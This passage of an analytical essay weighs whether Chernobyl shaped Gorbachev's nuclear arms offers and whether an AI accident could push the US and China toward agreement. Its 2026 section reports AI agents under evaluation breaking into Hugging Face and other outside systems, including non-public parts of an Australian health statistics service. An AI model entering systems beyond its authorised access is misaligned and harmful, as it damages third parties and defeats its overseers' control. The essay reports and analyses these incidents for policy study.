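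Economic strain explains Gorbachev's wish to stop the arms race better than his offer to abolish nuclear weapons. Warheads are a fairly cheap way to deter an enemy. When Reagan's advisers studied the January plan, a paper for the president warned that replacing "relatively inexpensive nuclear weapons" with conventional forces would cost more, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). This objection applies less to Moscow, which already had the larger conventional forces in Europe, but abolition was still not an obvious way to save money.

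Gorbachev was also not cutting the military budget yet. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo not to touch defence spending. In October 1986 he was worried about what the next round of the arms race would cost, rather than trying to save money immediately.

Chernobyl's cost to the Soviet budget is unlikely to have changed arms policy on its own, although Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, remembered the accident as a devastating blow to the economy. Zubok, in Aspects of History, puts the cost at 3 billion roubles in the first month, and Ryzhkov estimated about 8 billion by early 1989. The state budget was roughly 400 billion roubles a year. If Rhodes is right that the military-industrial complex took at least 40 percent of it, the whole cost of the accident to 1989 equalled less than three weeks of military-industrial spending.

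### Pressure from SDI

Admirers of Reagan often argue that SDI forced the Soviet Union to negotiate by threatening it with a technological race it could not win. Podvig tests this argument against Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* If it were right, the documents should show expensive new Soviet programmes and offers to trade missiles for limits on SDI, but Podvig finds little sign of either.

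In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large packages of work on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects were older than SDI, including a space-based laser begun in 1976, and the defence industry used the American programme to protect its own funding. Many never got past the planning stage. Soviet designers also had cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield. Zubok reports one calculation that put the cost at about a tenth of SDI's projected cost. Podvig concludes that SDI added little to the burden on the Soviet economy and hindered arms control, because Soviet leaders were prepared to postpone their cuts until Washington reconsidered SDI.

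He goes slightly too far when he says there is no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered a trade. The cautious draft for Reykjavik proposed a small one, in which the Soviet Union would accept 7,500 warheads instead of 8,000 if the Americans stayed in the ABM Treaty and kept their tests in the laboratory. The aim was to let the Soviet Union catch up during ten years without American tests in space. Another of the papers put the Soviet lag in space-based defences at four to five years.

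SDI mostly affected the conditions Gorbachev attached to his offers, and it explains the failure at Reykjavik better than it explains the offers. In March 1986, before the accident, he had suggested to the Politburo, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!" He didn't follow this advice until February 1987, and the INF Treaty came only after that. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that Gorbachev, Chernyaev and the diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin all denied being overawed by American military power. Their denials are weaker evidence than the documents, since they were unlikely to admit it.

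### Common security and the scientists

The idea of common security was circulating in Moscow before Gorbachev took office. Zubok writes that some well-placed Soviet analysts were promoting such ideas in 1982 and 1983 under the name "new thinking". Soviet scientists met Western campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons. After Geneva, Gorbachev brought two of these scientists, Velikhov and Sagdeev, into his inner group of advisers. Evangelista, in his work on the international disarmament movement, and Robert English, in his work on Soviet intellectuals, both argue that such contacts played a large part in the end of the Cold War.

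Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) give a first-hand example in *Citizen Scientist*. When von Hippel met Velikhov in Copenhagen in October 1985, the Reagan administration was suggesting that the Soviet Union might be cheating on its testing moratorium, and Velikhov wondered whether to invite outsiders in to check. By July 1986 American seismologists were recording earthquakes near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov had suggested this openness six months before Chernobyl, so the idea did not come from the accident, although the timing of the seismologists' work could suggest that it did.

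Gorbachev was less bold than one might expect about letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities. After hardliners in the Politburo objected strongly, he suggested to Velikhov that the monitoring should not go ahead. Velikhov later recalled replying, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If Velikhov remembered this correctly, Gorbachev was ready to give up an important piece of openness within about three months of the accident.

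The scientists' influence had limits as well. They thought SDI would not work, but Gorbachev still let the Reykjavik deal fail over it. When he finally separated INF from SDI in February 1987, an argument about American politics persuaded him, according to Savranskaya and Blanton. Yakovlev told him in a memorandum that if he wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was in office, he had to sign one on INF first.

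Chernobyl may have made the scientists' ideas easier for others to accept. Zubok quotes English as saying that the accident's message was "the opposite" of the Second World War's. The Soviet government had used memories of the war for decades to justify a military build-up, while the accident was an argument against secrecy and for rethinking security. This effect seems to have mattered more for officials who had ignored the new thinking than for Gorbachev, who had already included interdependence in his February speech to the party congress.

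### Gorbachev's convictions and Reagan's readiness

Gorbachev disliked nuclear weapons in a way that earlier Soviet leaders had not. By his own account, he refused to order a retaliatory strike in a simulation of an American attack: "I will not press the button even for training purposes." He also wanted to reform the country, and he and his allies thought that the pursuit of parity had blocked every attempt to raise living standards.

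The preparations for Reykjavik are good evidence that Gorbachev mattered personally. Senior officials with the same information produced a cautious draft, and he rejected it. But a belief he held in both January and October can't by itself explain why the Soviet offer changed in between. He was also not acting against his colleagues. Zubok finds that even the Politburo's conservatives supported disarmament, and Holloway suspects that the approved instructions set limits Gorbachev could not exceed.

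Reagan was more interested in the January plan than Gorbachev realised. He welcomed it in a public statement and wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Many of his officials disagreed, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of his arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda". In his formal reply, Reagan took up only the INF proposals. Gorbachev concluded that the West had dismissed the rest, so Reagan's private enthusiasm can't have encouraged him that spring.

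Gorbachev heard more encouraging views of Reagan that summer. In July the French president, François Mitterrand, told him that Reagan was "not without common sense and intuition" and that the American position could change. Nixon told him that the Geneva meeting had had a slow but undeniable effect on Reagan's thinking. Both conversations took place between the accident and the summit, so they are alternatives to Chernobyl as explanations for what changed in those months.

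Reagan's readiness helps to explain why Gorbachev thought a bold offer worth making and why it nearly succeeded, but the offer did not come from Reagan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*, the American side prepared little for the summit and brought no new initiatives.

### Zubok's two phases

In Boston Review, Zubok tries to fit the accident and the other causes into one account. He argues that Gorbachev at first treated disarmament as a way out of the deadlock with the West, which he had to end before he could reform the country, and after Chernobyl came to see it as part of remaking the world order. Zubok writes that worries about SDI had kept Gorbachev undecided until the accident "forced his hand".

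The division is useful, but the phases overlapped. Zubok himself finds the beginnings of the second phase in the party congress speech, two months before the accident. Gorbachev also went on making first-phase calculations long after the accident. When he reported to the Politburo on Reykjavik, he stressed the propaganda victory and the need to keep Soviet retaliation certain. In September, a few weeks before the summit, he praised the rescue workers at Chernobyl and, thinking of reform at home, said that a new Chernobyl should happen every day to make Russians wake up and move forward.

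Zubok also gives Chernobyl a lesser role, saying that it strengthened a commitment Gorbachev already had. He treats Gorbachev's idealism as the foundation of both reform and disarmament, and he ranks the reform programme and the new ideology it needed well above budget pressure.

The Chernobyl accident did not start Gorbachev's turn to deep cuts, because the testing moratorium, the January 1986 plan and the offer of on-site inspection all came before it. It could still have influenced the policy in other ways.

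Chernobyl may have sped up the policy. Gorbachev was clearly in more of a hurry by October, and anger at his experts could have made him quicker to overrule them. But his fear of another round of the arms race, the stalled talks in Geneva and the encouraging reports about Reagan can also explain the hurry, and they fit the terms of his offer better.

The evidence is strongest that Gorbachev used the Chernobyl accident to justify his policy of deep cuts, since he told his diplomats to do so in May 1986. He could have done this even if the accident had not changed his views on nuclear weapons.

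## Whether an AI accident could bring rival powers together

Some people who study the risks of AI expect a future accident to do what several of Rhodes's reviewers think Chernobyl did. They call this a warning shot, an accident that makes a larger danger vivid without being a global catastrophe itself. They argue that politicians find the worst AI risks hard to take seriously because nothing like them has happened yet. In their view, a warning shot would show American and Chinese leaders that the danger threatens both countries, and the leaders might then accept limits that they now refuse for fear of falling behind.

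The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". In a Guardian column of June 2026, Russell called for governments to introduce a licensing system with minimum safety standards before a catastrophe forces them to.

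The executive's remark is about regulation, which a government can introduce alone. Agreement between rivals is harder. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) comes closer to predicting such an agreement when it describes a "Chernobyl moment" after which people realise too late that they needed shared rules. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that the rivals may not need an accident, because a shared perception of threat may be enough to make them negotiate.

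Rhodes's 2023 interviews give the argument little support. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2023), in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons", and he favoured controlling it by law. His answer about AI did not mention Chernobyl, which he used elsewhere in the conversation to point out that an exploding reactor is nothing like a bomb. He did say that one scare, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, led the superpowers to cooperate in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but that crisis was about the weapons themselves.

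### The treaties that Chernobyl did produce

Chernobyl led to international agreements within months, but they dealt with nuclear accidents rather than arms reductions. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion and two weeks before the Reykjavik summit, the members of the IAEA adopted two conventions in Vienna. Both superpowers signed them that day. The first obliges a country to give immediate warning of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and to say what happened, when and where. The second sets out how countries request and provide help in a nuclear emergency.

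The link to the accident is much clearer for the two conventions than for the arms cuts. The Soviet Union had left Sweden to discover the fallout for itself, and the notification convention dealt with that failure. The drafters could work quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. But the notification convention leaves each government free to decide whether to report an accident involving nuclear weapons.

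One difference between an AI accident and Chernobyl partly helps the warning-shot argument. Power reactors and missiles were separate technologies, so Gorbachev had to draw a lesson about one from the failure of the other. In an AI accident, the system that failed might be the kind that the two countries were competing to build. Jake Sullivan (2026), formerly President Biden's national security adviser, notes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the same AI model can advance science and help to cause lethal harm, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly easy to draw.

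The lesson of an AI accident would therefore be more direct than Chernobyl's, but governments would have to give up more to act on it. A government gives up little by promising to report accidents. If it agreed to limit what its models could do, it would lose some of the advantage it was racing for. So an agreement like the 1986 conventions seems a likelier first result than one like the INF Treaty.

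### Other disasters

Researchers on AI governance have compared Chernobyl with three other well-known cases to find out when a shock leads to an international agreement.

| Event | What existed beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979: partial meltdown of an American reactor, with very little radiation released | The IAEA and its voluntary safety standards | No treaty, but voluntary IAEA safety reviews from 1982 |
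| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA and its guidelines on accidents | Two conventions in five months |
| The hole in the ozone layer, discovered in 1985 | A United Nations forum and substitutes for the chemicals responsible | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has since ratified |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization and its health regulations | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States and with no power of enforcement |

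The comparison suggests five conditions that make agreement more likely: a capable institution already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, a workable remedy is available, and the main governments have compatible interests.

The ozone case meets all five. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. By the time governments negotiated the treaty, the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes to sell, and it came to support controls. Shultz, who was also at Reykjavik, helped persuade the Reagan administration to back a strong agreement.

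COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than Chernobyl, but the agreement it produced was weaker and took much longer. The United States and China argued over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, while nobody could seriously dispute the source of the 1986 fallout. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for a worldwide one only after Chernobyl.

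Four cases are too few to establish five conditions, especially since the researchers chose cases that already came up often in discussions of AI. The conditions also overlap, because a good remedy can change a government's or a company's interests, as it did for DuPont. The 2011 Fukushima accident is a further complication, because it received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents and the IAEA was in place to respond, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Perhaps the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap.

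Gorbachev's case suggests three more conditions for agreements that limit the competition itself. He could overrule his military, he already had the January 1986 plan to work from, and Reagan also wanted deep cuts. One case can't show that all three are necessary, but this one is closer than the conventions to what people hope an AI accident would lead to.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The first real test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August, and OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had entered outside systems during tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar incidents at Meta and Google. According to EconoTimes'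 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI also said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Some of the American response plainly followed from these events. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents.

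States were already passing AI laws. California's law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents had been in force since January, according to The Paypers. Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its governor signed that law in July, so legislators must have drafted it before they could have learned much from the break-in.

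The company commitments are harder to trace to a cause. In late September several companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The break-ins are a good argument for outside audits and probably helped bring about these commitments. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, and some of that pressure would have existed without the break-ins.

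### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments had been discussing AI risks for some time before July. Sullivan describes a long meeting of officials and experts in Geneva in 2024, which produced no significant results. That November, after more than a year of negotiation, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, made a simple statement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

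After the incidents, the talks turned to AI accidents. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York for about eight hours. He said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

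The timing suggests that the summer's incidents influenced the proposal, and one would expect such incidents to lead to a notification channel. But eNCA's report attributes the two countries' interest to rising fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and mentions no particular accident. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the New York discussion as part of the existing trade negotiations, then in their eighth round. As with Chernobyl and the Stockholm agreement, the evidence for a causal link is mainly the order of events.

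The channel resembles the 1986 notification convention but is much less developed. The convention defines which accidents a country must report and what the report must contain. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes, the two governments still had not publicly explained what would count as an AI incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models. That could be more valuable, since it might prevent some accidents.

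Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

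### How well AI meets the conditions

The lack of an AI equivalent of the IAEA is probably the biggest obstacle to a quick treaty. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither has comparable inspectors or experience of drafting technical agreements. Trump is also unlikely to support a body that could set binding rules. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

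It was easier than expected to establish who was responsible in 2026, because the companies acknowledged what their models had done. It would be harder if a Chinese or American model damaged the other country's infrastructure, because the victim would have to take a rival's word that nobody had ordered the attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting incidents and could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

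The Australian incident crossed a border, but did no known damage comparable to fallout over half a continent. The 2026 incidents are therefore weak evidence of how rival powers would respond to a real disaster. A larger accident might produce more cooperation, though COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that scale alone would be enough.

Notification is a readily available remedy, but limits on dangerous models would be much harder to check. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but cannot easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the computer chips used to train AI models, much as they track weapons-grade uranium. Tracking chips could reveal large training projects, but it would not show what the finished models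 could do.

The political conditions are mixed. Xi has called for coordination, and Trump has been willing to meet him three times in a year. But the United States tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs could strain the truce between the two countries. In July, Trump said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". Reagan also wanted American superiority in some technologies, but he wanted to abolish the weapons he and Gorbachev were negotiating over. Trump has shown no similar wish to give up the most powerful AI.

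Gorbachev's power over his military has no close American equivalent in AI. Sullivan and McNamara stress that private companies, rather than the government, lead AI development in the United States. The December commitments suggest that the White House can get these companies to accept audits, but getting them to stop building more capable models would be much harder.

The two governments have also not publicly proposed anything as specific as the January 1986 plan, which had numbers and deadlines. Greminger supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It would give countries common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The compact could save time after an accident, as the IAEA's guidelines did in 1986, but it is deliberately light and would not require either country to give up a capability.

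### How an accident could make things worse

An accident can also make rivals trust each other less, as Chernobyl did for many American officials. If a Chinese model caused the damage, Americans might conclude that China was reckless and that the United States had to stay ahead. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) already uses Chernobyl in a similar way, blaming the disaster on poor safety measures and authoritarian mismanagement and warning that China's haste could lead to an AI disaster. The warning may be sound, but the article treats the danger as mainly a Chinese failing, whereas American laboratories were responsible for the 2026 break-ins described here.

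Some AI accidents would also show militaries what the technology can do. Chernobyl gave militaries no reason to want more RBMK reactors, but if an AI system accidentally broke into well-defended computers, a military might want a better system to do so deliberately. Even exchanging information about such an accident could be difficult, because the other side might learn from a full explanation how to repeat it. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, but that distrust could hinder progress.

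Some campaigners have openly hoped for a warning shot. The obvious objection is that this is reckless, because nobody can choose how large an accident will be or guarantee that people will be able to contain it. Estimates of the premature deaths from Chernobyl range from hundreds to tens of thousands, according to Foreign Affairs, and it is still in doubt whether the disaster helped arms control. The executive whom Russell quoted may have been making a grim prediction rather than expressing a wish. But someone who believes that only a disaster can make governments act has less reason to work on agreements beforehand, and the conventions of 1986 and the Montreal Protocol both depended on work done beforehand. The United States and China could decide what counts as a reportable AI incident before the next one happens.
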